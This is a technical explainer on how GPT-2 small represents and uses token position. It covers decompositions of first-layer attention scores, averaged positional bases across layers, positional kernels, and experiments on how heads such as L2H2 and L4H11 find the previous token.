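Kamoda and colleagues also measured how well each head's token–token term picks out pairs that are common in OpenWebText. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. L0H7 scored highest with 0.88 and L0H11 came second with 0.81, while L0H4 scored 0.69, L0H3 0.63 and L0H1 0.40. Neither post counts L0H11 among the heads that complete words, even though it scored higher than L0H4 and L0H3. A high score shows only that a head favours tokens that often occur together. To join word pieces, the head also needs position terms steep enough to keep its attention on the last few tokens.

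### The two mixed terms

The position–token and token–position terms combine one token with the other token's position. To measure how much each of the six terms matters, Kamoda and colleagues subtracted it from the scores, applied softmax again and compared the new weights a′ with the original weights a. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ_j a′_ij ln(a′_ij / a_ij)

which is zero if the weights stay the same and grows as they move apart.

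In L0H1 and L0H7, removing either mixed term changed the weights less than removing any of the other four. The bias–token term was important, although it doesn't depend on position. In both heads, it tends to give rarer tokens higher scores, whatever the query. Its rank correlation with token frequency is −0.68 in L0H7 and −0.31 in L0H1.

The test has three limitations. A large term can give a divergence near zero if it is about the same for every earlier token. The result also depends on the other terms. If one token already has nearly all the weight, removing a term that favours the second-highest token hardly changes anything, though the same term might determine which token gets the most weight when the scores are closer. An average over many texts can also hide a term that matters for only a few tokens.

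*Simply reverse engineering GPT2-small layer 0 part 1* reports that the mixed token–position term is small for most current tokens. Where it is larger, it is roughly a straight line, rising for some tokens and falling for others. Such a token makes the head's slope steeper or shallower, which changes how far back the head attends. In every head except L0H5, no current token changes the overall shape of the position preference.

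The position–token term also has a regular pattern in all heads except L0H5 and L0H11. It favours common tokens over rare ones for queries early in the window, and does the reverse for queries late in the window. The post offers no firm explanation for this pattern. The change is gradual, so the term varies little between tokens for queries near the middle, and a test at position 500 would measure it where it is weakest. Kamoda and colleagues' divergence test avoids this problem by covering the whole range of query positions.

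### Separate directions for token and position

GPT-2 can keep the mixed terms small partly because its token vectors and position vectors point in nearly unrelated directions. Two vectors at right angles have a cosine similarity of 0, and Gibson (2025), in *Positional embeddings in GPT-2 lie near(ish) the surface of a hypersphere*, reports a maximum of 0.15 between token and position vectors. That maximum comes from a glitch token, a vocabulary entry that hardly ever appeared in training.

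This maximum alone doesn't show that training pushed the two kinds of vector apart. Random vectors of 768 numbers are also nearly at right angles, with a typical cosine of about 0.04. GPT-2 has about 51 million token-position pairs, and the largest cosine among that many independent random pairs would be around 0.2.

According to *Simply reverse engineering GPT2-small layer 0 part 1*, about 55 of the 768 coordinates carry most of the position signal. The 50 most important of these lie almost entirely within the 100 or so directions that the token embedding table uses least. Random vectors would spread over all the coordinates and show no such division.

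The post also tested the separation on the running model. It ranked the coordinates by how strongly the position embeddings use them, then set parts of the position and token tables to zero and measured the prediction error. Keeping only the top 60 coordinates of the position table left the error almost unchanged, so the other 708 add little. Removing the token values from about the top 30 coordinates reduced the error.

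GPT-2 uses the same token table both to represent the input and to score possible next tokens, but the test changed only the input side. The author suggests that this is why training had not already found such an easy improvement. The token values in those coordinates may interfere with the position signal at the input but help with predictions at the output, so training a single table could only produce a compromise. Even if this explanation is wrong, the result shows that a small set of coordinates can supply nearly all the position information the model needs.

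Separate directions for token and position let each head treat the two differently. For example, a head can use the position coordinates in its keys and ignore them in its queries. Separate directions don't force the mixed terms to zero, though, because the matrix M can connect any direction with any other. Their small size therefore depends on the learned matrices as well as on the two embedding tables.

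### How LayerNorm ties them together

The shared σ in LayerNorm ties the token and position vectors together even when they are at right angles. If the two are uncorrelated, their variances add:

σ_i² = var(e_i) + var(p_i)

A larger variance in either the token vector or the position vector shrinks the other's contribution. Rare tokens tend to have larger variances (the rank correlation between variance and frequency is −0.63 in Kamoda and colleagues' data), so their position signal is slightly weaker than a common token's when it reaches the heads. Row 0, the position vector with by far the largest variance, contributes to the heavy attention to the first token.

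Gibson argues that GPT-2 reduces this problem by keeping its position vectors at nearly the same length. After the mean is out of the way, σ is proportional to the length of the sum, so the token part that reaches a head is proportional to

e / |e + p_i|

The squared length of the sum is |e|² + |p_i|² + 2 e · p_i. The last term is small because the vectors are nearly at right angles. If every position vector also has the same length C, then

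|e + p_i| ≈ √(|e|² + C²)

This no longer depends on i, so the token part is the same at every position. For example, a head that matches "iens" with " sap" gets the same token–token term at position 200 as at position 900.

Treating the token and position vectors as orthogonal is reasonable for most of the position table. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* gives the length of the position vectors as about 3.35 after position 100. With a token vector of length 3, the sum has a length of √(9 + 11.2), or about 4.5. Even at the maximum cosine of 0.15, including the dot product of the two vectors would change this length by only about 7%.

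The assumption fails at the start of the table, where the lengths vary much more. If a row had a length of 10, its sum with the same token vector would have a length of about 10.4, and the token part would shrink from 67% of the total length to 29%. A head would then get a much weaker token signal from that position. The assumption also fails at the last row, where unusually small values make the token part a larger share of the total than elsewhere.

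Even where the lengths are constant, the argument works in only one direction. It makes the token part independent of position, but the position part is

p_i / √(|e|² + C²)

which still depends on the token. With C = 3.35, a token vector of length 3.5 instead of 2.5 makes the position part about 14% smaller. To remove this effect as well, the token vectors would also need equal lengths, and they don't have them. Gibson's post also contains no experiment on whether this benefit is why training kept the lengths steady.

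The remaining effect is small near the middle of the window and larger near the end. *Contextual attention heads in the first layer of GPT-2* examined it with " the" as the current token. The length of the combined vector differs from its average by at most 15%, which changes the position part of the score in proportion. Near position 500 that part is close to 0, so the change is negligible. Near position 1000 it is about 5, so the change can reach 0.75. Since e^0.75 is about 2.1, the length of a token's vector alone could roughly double or halve its unnormalised weight relative to an average token at the same position.

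Replacing every σ with an average loses this effect. *Simply reverse engineering GPT2-small layer 0 part 1* does this, and its totals in a worked example were consistently 0.5 to 1 below the true values. Most of that error cancels in softmax because it is similar for all the earlier tokens. The six-term split is exact because it keeps each token's actual σ. Kamoda and colleagues still needed a typical σ for their position curves, so they used the average over the vocabulary. They also drew the position–position term with the largest and smallest σ.

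Even exact attention scores don't fully explain the first layer. The position terms favour a token's neighbours even when the token is already a complete word, and Kamoda and colleagues leave open how the model turns off the joining of word pieces in such cases. The scores also determine only where a head reads from. What the head adds to the residual stream depends on W_V and the output matrix, which the split into position and token terms doesn't cover.

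The split is exact only in layer 0, where the residual stream is just a token embedding plus a position embedding. *Positional kernels of attention heads* separates position from content in later layers too, by assuming that each head's keys contain a fixed signal for each position.

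## Average position signals and the reach of heads across all layers

After the first layer, researchers can no longer separate position from content using the weights alone, but they can do so by averaging over texts. If they run GPT-2 on thousands of texts and average the residual stream at position 300, the differences between the texts mostly cancel. What the model computes from position alone remains, because it is the same for every text.

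### Splitting an activation into four parts

Song and Zhong's *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context* applies this idea at every layer. It writes the stream in text c at position t as a sum of four vectors:

h_(c,t) = μ + pos_t + ctx_c + resid_(c,t)

The global mean μ is the average over all texts and positions. The position part pos_t is the average at position t over all texts, minus μ. The context part ctx_c is the average over all positions in text c, minus μ. The residual is what remains. The vectors pos_t form the positional basis.

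The table shows the split for two texts and three positions, using one invented number in place of each 768-number vector.

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Average | Context part |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text A | 10 | 10 | 16 | 12 | +2 |
| Text B | 4 | 10 | 10 | 8 | −2 |
| Average | 7 | 10 | 13 | 10 | |
| Position part | −3 | 0 | +3 | | |

The global mean is 10. The value for text A at position 3 is 10 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 16, where the 1 is the residual. At position 2 the residuals are −2 in text A and +2 in text B, so they cancel in the average for that position.

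At the model's input, the positional basis is nearly the position table, with pos_t equal to row t minus the mean row if the words at position t are on average like the words elsewhere. The error from the particular words is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of texts. In later layers, pos_t also includes anything position-dependent that heads and MLPs have added, such as signals from the causal mask, and averaging can't separate these sources. Yedidia's extended positional embedding is meant to capture the same signal by repeating one token at every position instead of averaging over texts.

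### The position curve from layer to layer

Song and Zhong cut OpenWebText into windows of 512 tokens, so their figures cover only the first half of GPT-2's positions. They also removed the first token of each window because its activations are unusual. The position vectors have an estimated rank of about 11, averaged over the layers, meaning they vary noticeably along about 11 directions in the 768-dimensional space. This is more than the three components that account for most of the position table's variance, because the rank estimate also counts weaker directions.

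The position and context vectors are almost at right angles. Their incoherence, measured as absolute cosine similarity, is 0.051, close to the 0.04 typical of random vectors of this dimension. A head can therefore read the average position signal with little interference from the topic of the text, and can read the topic with little interference from position.

The third figure, a relative norm of 0.84, is the largest singular value of the position parts divided by the largest singular value of the activations after subtracting μ. The largest singular value measures how strong a set of vectors is along its single strongest direction. A ratio near 1 means that position accounts for nearly all the variation along that direction. The ratio doesn't cover the hundreds of weaker directions, so it isn't the share of the stream that represents position.

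The average of 0.84 also combines very different layers. The ratio stays between about 0.97 and 1.00 through the first eight layers, but drops to 0.075 after the final layer. The model predicts the next token from the final layer's output, and exact position is rarely useful for that, so it makes sense for the position signal to fade somewhat. However, Quemy (2026), in *Function Lives Where Variance Doesn't*, found that 90% of the variance in GPT-2 small's final layer lies in two directions that correlate with neither position nor token frequency. Directions that strong would lower the ratio even if the position signal kept its full size.

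Song and Zhong found the same kind of position curve on text unlike the model's training data, so the curve is unlikely to reflect only which words tend to appear at each position in web pages. Averaging can also reveal a position pattern in models without a position table. *Visualizing LLM Latent Space Geometry Through Dimensionality Reduction* reports one in the averaged activations of Meta's Llama, but unlike GPT-2's, it disappears after the first few principal components.

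Some evidence points to a separate position signal that doesn't depend on averages. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) divides GPT-2 small's residual stream after layer 4 into subspaces without telling the algorithm what to look for. The paper searches for inputs whose activations match a given input's within a single subspace. In one subspace, the matches seem to share a position rather than a word or topic, with examples near positions 119, 384 and 565.

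### Position and content in the attention scores

The four-part split also divides attention scores. Ignoring LayerNorm and constant offsets, the unscaled score between positions i and j is h_iᵀ W h_j, where W is the head's product W_Qᵀ W_K (the matrix M in the first-layer formula). The query and key each have four parts, so the score has 16 terms. Leaving out the global mean and combining context and residual into one text-dependent part reduces these to four: position–position, position–text, text–position and text–text.

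Song and Zhong found that the position–position term drives the attention pattern in heads that attend to neighbouring tokens. The position vectors vary smoothly, so when this term is high for one nearby token, it is also high for the tokens around it. Induction heads depend instead on the text–text term, which is large where the query and key carry matching tokens.

The weights of many heads show a corresponding structure:

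W = V L Vᵀ + D + noise

The columns of V are the main directions of the positional basis, and L is a small square matrix. For a query x and key y, V L Vᵀ contributes (Vᵀx)ᵀ L (Vᵀy), which depends only on the coordinates of x and y along those directions. The diagonal matrix D contributes Σ d_n x_n y_n, which is large when x and y are alike, provided the entries d_n are mostly positive. A head can thus compare positions through V L Vᵀ and match content through D.

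The formula can only be approximate. A head's queries and keys have 64 numbers each, so W has rank 64 at most. If all 768 diagonal entries of D are nonzero, D has rank 768 and the noise term has to account for the difference in rank. In that case, D describes a tendency to match similar inputs rather than a component that the head contains.

Song and Zhong computed scores from μ + pos_t alone to see how common short-range preferences are. In over 43% of the heads (at least 62 of 144), the highest score falls on the current token for most positions. This may come from comparing positions, but the global mean can also put the peak there. It adds the same vector to every query, so it can produce the same upward slope as the query constant b_Q does in layer 0. The 43% figure includes heads that favour the current token for either reason.

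### When the parts separate

Song and Zhong's Theorem 2 gives conditions under which position and context act almost independently in attention. Write the query as p + c and the key as p′ + c′, where p and p′ are position parts and c and c′ are context parts. Suppose W is a sum of a limited number of terms a_k u_k v_kᵀ, where every u_k and v_k is either a position direction or a context direction and the coefficients a_k are bounded. Sorting these terms by type gives four matrices, W_pp, W_pc, W_cp and W_cc. Then

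exp(query · W · key) = (1 + O(ε)) exp(pᵀW_pp p′) exp(pᵀW_pc c′) exp(cᵀW_cp p′) exp(cᵀW_cc c′)

where ε is the largest overlap between a position direction and a context direction. O(ε) stands for an error of at most a constant times ε.

The theorem lets each factor in the expanded product use only its own piece of W, whereas ordinary algebra would use the full W in every factor. The dot product of a context vector with a term built from position directions is at most ε, so the score changes very little, which multiplies the attention weight by a number close to 1. Training could therefore adjust how a head compares positions without much effect on how it matches content.

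The theorem assumes that W has this sparse form, which the approximate structure of the weights only partly supports. The theorem also omits the residual, which contains most of a token's own identity. The constant matters too, because GPT-2's scores are so large. If a term adds 20 to the score when both vectors match it fully, an overlap of 0.05 on one side still adds 1, which nearly triples the attention weight.

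### Positional kernels

The positional basis shows what position information is available. To see how far back a head reaches with it, Gibson (2025), in *Decomposing Attention To Find Context-Sensitive Neurons*, defines the positional kernel, the attention pattern that remains when content doesn't distinguish the positions. The method writes each key as a position component P_i plus a content component E_i. Since exp(a + b) = exp(a) exp(b), the attention weight from position n to position i becomes

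a_ni = kernel_i × content_i / Σ_j (kernel_j × content_j)

kernel_i = softmax_i(q_n · P_i / 8)

content_i = exp(q_n · E_i / 8)

Suppose the kernel over three tokens is 60%, 30% and 10%, and their content factors are 1, 1 and 6. The products are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.6. Dividing each by their sum, 1.5, gives final weights of 40%, 20% and 40%. The third token gets as much attention as the first because its larger content factor offsets its smaller kernel weight.

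LayerNorm's shared divisor rules out an exact split, so in layer 0 Gibson uses the approximation

P_i = √768 · W_K (p_i − p_n) / √(|p_i|² + C²)

where p_i is row i of the position table and C is a typical token-vector length, the midpoint of the range over the vocabulary. The content component includes row n to compensate for subtracting it here. Near the query, p_i − p_n is small, so an inaccurate denominator does little harm, and most first-layer heads put most of their attention there. The approximation typically moves about 5% of the attention to different positions.

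For a query " the" at position 500, the first-layer kernels fall into three types. L0H7 attends mainly to the last few tokens, L0H9's attention decays slowly over a much longer stretch, and L0H5 attends nearly uniformly to the whole text. The kernels depend only weakly on the query token and often keep the same shape when the query's position changes, so a head's reach can reasonably be treated as a fixed property.

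A single number, the effective token count, expresses this reach:

ETC = 1 / Σ_i kernel_i²

A kernel spread evenly over m tokens has an ETC of m. The kernel of 60%, 30% and 10% has an ETC of 1 / 0.46, or about 2.2. If the weight falls by a factor of e every 50 tokens, the ETC is about 100, because the small weights further back also count. Many later heads attend heavily to the start of the text, so the calculation leaves out the first five or so positions and applies softmax to the rest.

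### Heads that summarise the recent text

Six of the slowly decaying heads (L0H0, L0H2, L0H6, L0H8, L0H9 and L0H10) are contextual attention heads. Their kernels are broad and their scores depend only weakly on content. Gibson shows that these two properties make their combined output much easier to predict than one would expect from softmax.

The difficulty is the denominator Σ_j (kernel_j × content_j), because it includes every token so far. If one models the tokens as independent draws from the same distribution, with the current token fixed, its variance is

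Var(denominator) ≈ Var(content) × Σ_j kernel_j² = Var(content) / ETC

If a head averages evenly over 100 tokens, its denominator varies a tenth as much as a single token's content factor, compared with almost half as much if it averages over five. These figures assume that tokens are drawn independently, which isn't true of real text, but the measured denominators of the six heads were still fairly stable. Those of L0H0, L0H6 and L0H8 varied most, because these heads' scores depend on how many common words such as "the" and "of" the text contains. Some of the outliers came from computer code.

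Gibson therefore took the denominators from one sample text and treated them as constants. With one shared kernel for all six heads, their joint contribution to a neuron in the layer-0 MLP is approximately

Σ_i kernel_i × g(x_i)

where g(x_i) is a fixed number for each token in the vocabulary, computed from the weights. Every recent token pushes the neuron up or down by its own amount, weighted by how near it is. For neuron 704, "colour", "BBC" and "Labour" push up, and "color", "Texas" and "baseball" push down, so the neuron separates British and Commonwealth English from American English. It was not active on the sample text, so its role comes from the weights rather than from examples in that text.

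On 1,000 texts from OpenWebText, the prediction had a median correlation of 0.95 with the real contribution of the six heads across such neurons, and the median share of variance left unexplained was 14%. Gibson put " the" at the current position in these tests, so the result is less certain for other query tokens. The prediction was also consistently too low for one neuron on passages from the Bible, where common words are unusually frequent.

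### Kernels in the later layers

*Positional kernels of attention heads* covers only the first layer, where P_i can be computed from the weights. In later layers, averaging the keys at each position over about 500 texts gives an estimate of P_i. If the content component has the same average at every position, the average key at position i is P_i plus a constant vector. Like b_K, this constant has no effect on attention. This method is close to passing the positional basis through W_K, except that LayerNorm acts on each text's activations before the averaging.

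The kernels in GPT-2 small's later layers fall into the same three types. With the query at position 512, layers 2 to 4 contain many local heads, which may extract grammatical structure from adjacent words. Layer 1 has more slowly decaying and nearly uniform heads, many of which behave almost like fixed kernels regardless of content. The model may summarise the surrounding text before it works on local structure, though measuring how far heads reach can't establish that order.

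Three induction heads in layer 5, L5H0, L5H1 and L5H5, have nearly uniform kernels. This fits the finding that text–text terms drive induction heads. A head that has to find the last mention of "Marta" anywhere in the text would miss distant matches if its kernel favoured recent tokens.

The assumption behind the estimate is weakest where content and position are linked. The first token of a text differs systematically from the others, which is one reason to leave out the first few positions. Averaging also removes any position signal that depends on the text.

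### Position signals that averages miss

A sentence count is one such signal. Position 200 may be in the fifth sentence of one text and the twelfth of another, so averaging across texts at that position mixes the two, and most of the signal ends up in the residual. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) reports learned features that track distance from the start of a sentence or paragraph, and others that track distance from the start of the text. Only those that track distance from the start of the text follow absolute position closely enough for the average to capture them fully.

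The residual also contains every effect that depends on a token and its position together. Suppose a head made "not" raise a value at even positions and "never" lower it there by the same amount. If both words were equally common, the two effects would cancel in the position average. This would matter less if the residual were small, but the relative norm doesn't measure the residual's size, because it compares only the strongest directions.

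Averaging attention over something other than texts picks out different heads. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (Adler, Byers and Crovella, 2026) averages each head's attention from one token to another, such as from "was" to "October", over all the places where the pair occurs. It then measures how far the head's attention in a particular text departs from this average. The heads that depart most include some known for learning from the prompt, but also positional heads. Positional heads are to be expected here because an average over token pairs mixes near and distant occurrences, just as an average over texts mixes different words.

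A strong average signal may also have no effect on the model's output. Quemy removed the variation along the two dominant directions of the final layer, keeping the mean, and predictions did not get worse. Small pushes along the eight directions of highest variance changed the next-token distribution by an average Kullback–Leibler divergence of 0.12, while equally large pushes in random directions changed it by 0.56. These directions don't represent position, so the result doesn't directly test the positional basis, but it does mean that the basis's dominance in the first eight layers is not evidence that later components use it. Showing that they use it requires intervening on the model as it runs.

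### Replacing attention with a fixed pattern

*Commutator-Based Symmetry Analysis Identifies Replaceable Attention Heads in Transformers* (Thornton, 2026) averages each head's attention over four texts at a length of 64 tokens and tests whether the average depends only on the distance between query and key. Each head's score is the mismatch between its average pattern and shifted copies of that pattern, divided by the same mismatch for a random matrix. Seven of GPT-2 small's 144 heads scored below 0.5, the cutoff for a positional head, and all seven are in layers 0 to 4.

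Thornton averaged the attention of these heads at each distance and used the result as a fixed pattern for every text. Using these patterns in the six most regular heads raised perplexity, a measure of prediction error, by 0.3%. Doing the same for the seventh, L0H4, brought the increase to 2.5%. Thornton used few texts, and the number of positional heads ranged from three to seven depending on the choice of texts and length.

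Only seven heads pass Thornton's test, far fewer than the 62 or more whose average signals favour the current token in Song and Zhong's count, because the two criteria differ. A head whose position component peaks at the current token can still attend mainly by content if its text-dependent terms are larger. A head that sends most of its attention to the first token also fails Thornton's test, since the distance to that token changes with every query.

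A control experiment makes the small effect harder to interpret. Thornton also fixed seven heads that were far from positional, each at its own average attention pattern, without requiring the pattern to depend on distance. Perplexity fell by 0.2%, so positional heads are not the only ones whose attention can be fixed with little effect on perplexity. They differ in needing only one number per distance, while the other heads needed a full table with a number for every pair of positions. Giving those other heads uniform attention instead raised perplexity by 89%.

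Average attention is also a poor guide to why a head attends where it does. The most regular head, L0H1, attends mostly to the current token because identical tokens match, as Kamoda and colleagues found. L0H5 is also on the list, although its positional kernel is nearly uniform. It attends to copies of the current token, and the only copy present in every text is the token itself. Averaged over texts, both kinds of matching look like a preference for distance zero. A 64-token window leaves little room for distant copies, so longer texts with many repeated words would be a harder test of whether a fixed pattern can replace L0H5.

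## How heads find the previous token

GPT-2 small can still pick out the previous token when ten consecutive positions share the same position vector. Yedidia found this in August 2023 by changing the position table and running the model. Changing the table is a more direct test of what the model uses than averaging its activations.

A commenter on *GPT-2′s positional embedding matrix is a helix* proposed that the previous-token heads work by applying one rotation to every query. If so, merging neighbouring rows of the position embedding table should have ruined these heads, which is not what happened.

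### Averaging neighbouring rows

Yedidia divided the position embedding table into groups of consecutive rows and replaced every row with the average of its group. Groups of 5, 10 or 20 rows left the output almost unchanged, and performance began to break down with groups of around 50 or 100. With groups of 10, the table has only 103 different rows, and nine times out of ten the current token and the previous one get the same row.

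Yedidia's main test was a prompt to repeat quoted strings, with more than ten worked examples before the last request. When the last string was " apple orange", the model gave " apple" or a variant of it over 99% probability as the first word of the reply. With the two words swapped, " orange" got over 99%. Both results held with the averaged table, although it no longer encoded which word came first. The attention patterns of the main previous-token heads, L2H2, L3H3 and L4H11, also stayed nearly the same.

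This is weak evidence about the model's general performance. Yedidia did not report prediction loss over a large body of text or define what counted as breaking down. The test can also miss damage when the prompt is easy. If the probability of the correct answer fell from 99.9% to 99%, a wrong answer would become ten times as likely, but the test would show no change.

Averaging should harm the first layer most. Its attention scores depend only on the tokens and their position embeddings, so averaging gives all the keys in a group the same position terms. A head with a steep slope can then no longer attend more to the previous token than to one eight positions back in the same group based on position. When a reader asked about the early layers, Yedidia posted plots for all 144 heads and, after a quick look, said that averaging changed little for most of them but mattered for L0H4 and L0H7.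 Both heads join word pieces. L0H3 does too, but Yedidia's reply doesn't mention it.

Copying " apple" hardly requires joining word pieces, so this damage may not show up on the prompt, though it might on ordinary text. When Thornton gave seven heads fixed attention patterns, L0H4 accounted for more of the increase in prediction error than the other six combined.

### Blocking attention between neighbours

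If the averaged rows don't separate neighbouring tokens, the model must get their order from somewhere else. Yedidia suggested the causal mask, which makes early heads that attend broadly produce slightly different outputs at each position that later heads can use.

To test this, Yedidia kept the original table but zeroed the attention from every fifth position to the one just before it in layers 0 to 3. This disrupted L4H11's attention pattern, so L4H11 depends on earlier heads moving information between neighbouring positions.

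The experiment doesn't show what that information is. When an early head attends from " cat" to " black" in "the black cat", it can copy a position signal, the identity of " black", or both, and setting the attention to zero removes both kinds of information. L4H11 could therefore find the previous token partly by looking for a token that matches the copied identity. It would also need some signal of nearness, because " black" may occur many times in a text. Nobody appears to have repeated either experiment on a larger set of texts, or separated the two kinds of information.

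### How many previous-token heads there are

The number of previous-token heads depends on the definition. Yedidia averaged each head's attention at every distance over a set of prompts. In 69 of the 144 heads, the highest average was at distance 1, the previous token. Yedidia ranked these heads by dividing the second-highest average by the highest, so a lower ratio means a sharper preference for the previous token.

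The table's last column gives the share of attention the previous token would get if the current token got none and the weight fell by that same ratio at each further step back.

| Head | Second-highest average divided by highest | Implied share for the previous token |
|---|---|---|
| L4H11 | 0.01 | 99% |
| L5H6 | 0.18 | 82% |
| L2H2, L3H3 | 0.33 | 67% |
| L6H8 | 0.43 | 57% |
| L7H0 | 0.45 | 55% |
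| L2H4 | 0.46 | 54% |
| L1H0 | 0.47 | 53% |
| L3H7 | 0.50 | 50% |
| L8H7 | 0.51 | 49% |
| L3H2 | 0.52 | 48% |

Yedidia takes the ratio of 0.33 to mean that L3H3 gives the previous token about twice as much attention as all other tokens combined. This is true only if attention declines steadily with distance, as assumed in the last column. The ratio compares attention at only two distances. If 200 distant tokens each got 0.2% of the attention, together they would get 40% of it without changing the ratio.

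Measurements by Adler and colleagues suggest that the difference is large. On repeated sequences of random tokens, L1H0 gave the previous token 18% of its attention, compared with an implied 53%. L2H3 and L2H5 gave it 30% and 33%, though neither is on Yedidia's list. Random tokens differ from Yedidia's prompts, so the figures aren't strictly comparable.

A high rank also doesn't mean that a head ignores content. L6H8 departs most from its average behaviour in set phrases such as "to say the least" and "as quickly as I could", where Adler and colleagues found it attending to "say" or "as", one or two tokens back. A single head may not be the right unit to count. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) split the weights of a four-layer language model into simple parts and found previous-token behaviour spread across several heads.

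### The position signal after the first layers

L2H2 reads the residual stream after two layers have added to it. To see what the position signal looks like by then, Yedidia filled all 1,024 positions with one token, such as " hello", recorded the stream at a given layer, and subtracted its mean over the positions. The result is the extended positional embedding. Repeating a different token gives almost the same result. Before layer 0, the extended positional embeddings are the rows of the position table minus their mean.

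At layer 2, the position vectors still form a helix, with about a third as many values far from zero as the original table. The three main directions of this helix span nearly the same space as those of the original. The angles between the two spaces are 8, 9 and 10 degrees, where 0 means identical and 90 means no overlap. But the two helices follow different paths within that space, so row 300 of the original table is a poor approximation of the vector that represents position 300 at layer 2.

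When the input is a single repeated token, any position signal must originate in the position table. *Extending the Context of Pretrained LLMs by Dropping Their Positional Embeddings* (2025) proves that a masked transformer without position encodings gives the same output at every position if all its input tokens are identical, because every head averages identical vectors, however many there are. The mask in GPT-2 can therefore change the table's signal in this test, but it can't create one.

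Yedidia suggests that early heads with nearly uniform attention do the reshaping. These heads could also restore order within a group of averaged rows. For example, suppose row j of a toy table contains only the number j, and we average the rows in groups of five. A head with uniform attention outputs the mean of all the rows so far.

| Position | Original row | Averaged row | Mean of averaged rows so far |
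|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 7 | 2.83 |
| 6 | 6 | 7 | 3.43 |
| 7 | 7 | 7 | 3.88 |
| 8 | 8 | 7 | 4.22 |
| 9 | 9 | 7 | 4.50 |

The averaged rows are identical, but the mean rises at every step because the mask lets each position include one more 7. The steps are still about 0.5 near position 500, where the new rows are far above the mean of the earlier ones. This works for the steady drift along the helix's axis, but the steps shrink as the text gets longer for the circular part, whose values stay within fixed limits.

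Nobody has measured whether GPT-2 recovers order in this way. The arithmetic also doesn't explain the breakdown at groups of 50 or 100, since the mean would keep rising at those sizes. Wide groups flatten the coil and blur the first layer's local heads over longer stretches, and either effect could cause the breakdown.

Yedidia then averaged the extended positional embeddings themselves in groups of 10. Doing this just before L2H2 severely damaged its attention pattern, but doing it just before L4H11 changed little. So L2H2 needs fine position detail from the residual stream, which is still available when only the original table is averaged. L4H11 relies mostly on other information that earlier layers add to the stream.

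### How an early head picks out its neighbour

Aiming the query straight at the previous token's point on the helix would barely separate that token from its neighbours, because the cosine in the score is almost flat at its peak. Yedidia concluded from the raw scores that L2H2 instead uses a query that points along the curve, in the direction of later positions. On the circular part of the helix, with radius r and angle ω per position, a query at position i then gives the key at position j a score of

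r² sin ω(j − i)

which changes fastest near the query. If the helix makes one turn every 400 positions, neighbouring tokens near the peak of the cosine differ by about 0.0001r², while the sine separates them by about 0.016r², or 127 times as much. The larger gap matters because token vectors and the outputs of other heads leak into the position directions and could easily swamp a small one. The commenter's idea of a single rotation still applies, since turning any point on a circle by a quarter turn gives the direction of travel there. The angle is just much larger than one step back.

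However, the sine's scores keep rising past the current token rather than peaking at the previous one. The causal mask removes the future tokens, which would leave the current token with the highest score. But L2H2 also lowers the score of any token that matches the current one, including the current token itself, so the head attends to the previous token instead.

The next table uses invented scores to show one attention row, for the query at " good" in "The film was long but very good." Scores rise by 1 with each position, and any token that matches the query token loses 4. In the last column, a second " very" replaces " good".

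| Position | Token | Raw score without penalty | Score after mask and penalty | Weight | Weight if position 6 is " very" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The | 0 | 0 | 0% | 1% |
| 1 | film | 1 | 1 | 1% | 3% |
| 2 | was | 2 | 2 | 3% | 8% |
| 3 | long | 3 | 3 | 8% | 21% |
| 4 | but | 4 | 4 | 23% | 57% |
| 5 | very | 5 | 5 | 61% | 3% |
| 6 | good | 6 | 2 | 3% | 8% |
| 7 | . | 7 | removed | 0% | 0% |

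The previous token gets 61% of the attention, and the next-highest weight is 0.37 times as large, close to L2H2's measured ratio of 0.33. With "very very", the penalty applies to both copies, and most of the attention goes to " but", two tokens back. The head has no separate way to penalise the current position, so a repeated word disrupts a task that is supposed to depend on position. Yedidia saw the same failure in L4H11, whose otherwise clean pattern breaks where a token occurs twice in a row.

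Six early heads (L1H0, L2H2, L2H4, L3H2, L3H3 and L3H7) show the lower score at the current token in Yedidia's plots. This makes the mechanism plausible, but Yedidia didn't remove the slope or the penalty separately to check whether attention to the previous token disappears. The sine also can't be the whole score over long distances, because it reaches its maximum again three quarters of a turn back, which is 300 positions in this example. Something else has to lower the scores of distant tokens, such as a rising bias–position term like the first layer's.

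### What L4H11 does differently

L4H11's raw scores peak at the previous token itself, before the mask has any effect. Yedidia argues that a head can't produce such a peak on its own because, unlike matching tokens, finding the token one position back isn't a basic operation for a head. On this account, L4H11 must be combining the rougher signals of the six earlier heads. The blocking experiment fits this explanation.

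The general argument goes too far, because a first-layer head in another model does produce the peak on its own. *The previous token head and the "look-back-two" head* examines a two-layer transformer without MLPs, using sequences of random tokens. With only the position vectors as input, L0H3's score for a query at position 8 was highest at position 7, followed by positions 6 and 8, which were about equal. After softmax, position 7 got nearly all the attention. With the token vectors included, most of the attention went to positions 0 and 7, and positions 6 and 8 got about 7% each.

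Another first-layer head in that model attends mainly to the token two positions back. From position vectors alone, it gives that token 59% of its attention and the previous token 28%. A learned position table can therefore support the direct method that GPT-2's early heads seem not to use. However, these plots cover only an early query, and the post gives no comparable test near position 500. The method fails for a query at position 1, where the position vectors alone don't direct attention to position 0.

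Training can also shape position embeddings to help a head find the previous token. In *Sparse attention 4*, Liu trained a single attention layer to copy the second-to-last of four tokens. The layer failed without position vectors and mostly succeeded with them. Training moved the previous token's position vector to the opposite side from the other three, and the learned matrices gave higher attention scores to pairs of vectors on opposite sides. Separating one position vector was enough only because the task has a single query position, unlike GPT-2.

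Rotary encoding makes the direct method easier. *Round and Round We Go! What makes Rotary Positional Encodings useful?* (Barbero, Vitvitskyi et al., 2024) describes a previous-token head in the first layer of Google's Gemma 7B that relies on the fastest rotations. The fastest turns by one radian per token, so its contribution to the score falls 46% from its peak just one token away from the target. The drop is much smaller on a slowly turning helix.

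Yedidia also tested what L4H11 contributes to the model's output. The prompt asked the model to repeat " ninja turtle pirate", and the reply had already reached " ninja". The model gave " turtle" a probability of 99%. Yedidia then edited L4H11's attention so that the head's output would mark " pirate", instead of " turtle", as the token after " ninja", and doubled that output. The probability of " pirate" rose to 65% and that of " turtle" fell to 26%. This change is expected if an induction head reads L4H11's output.

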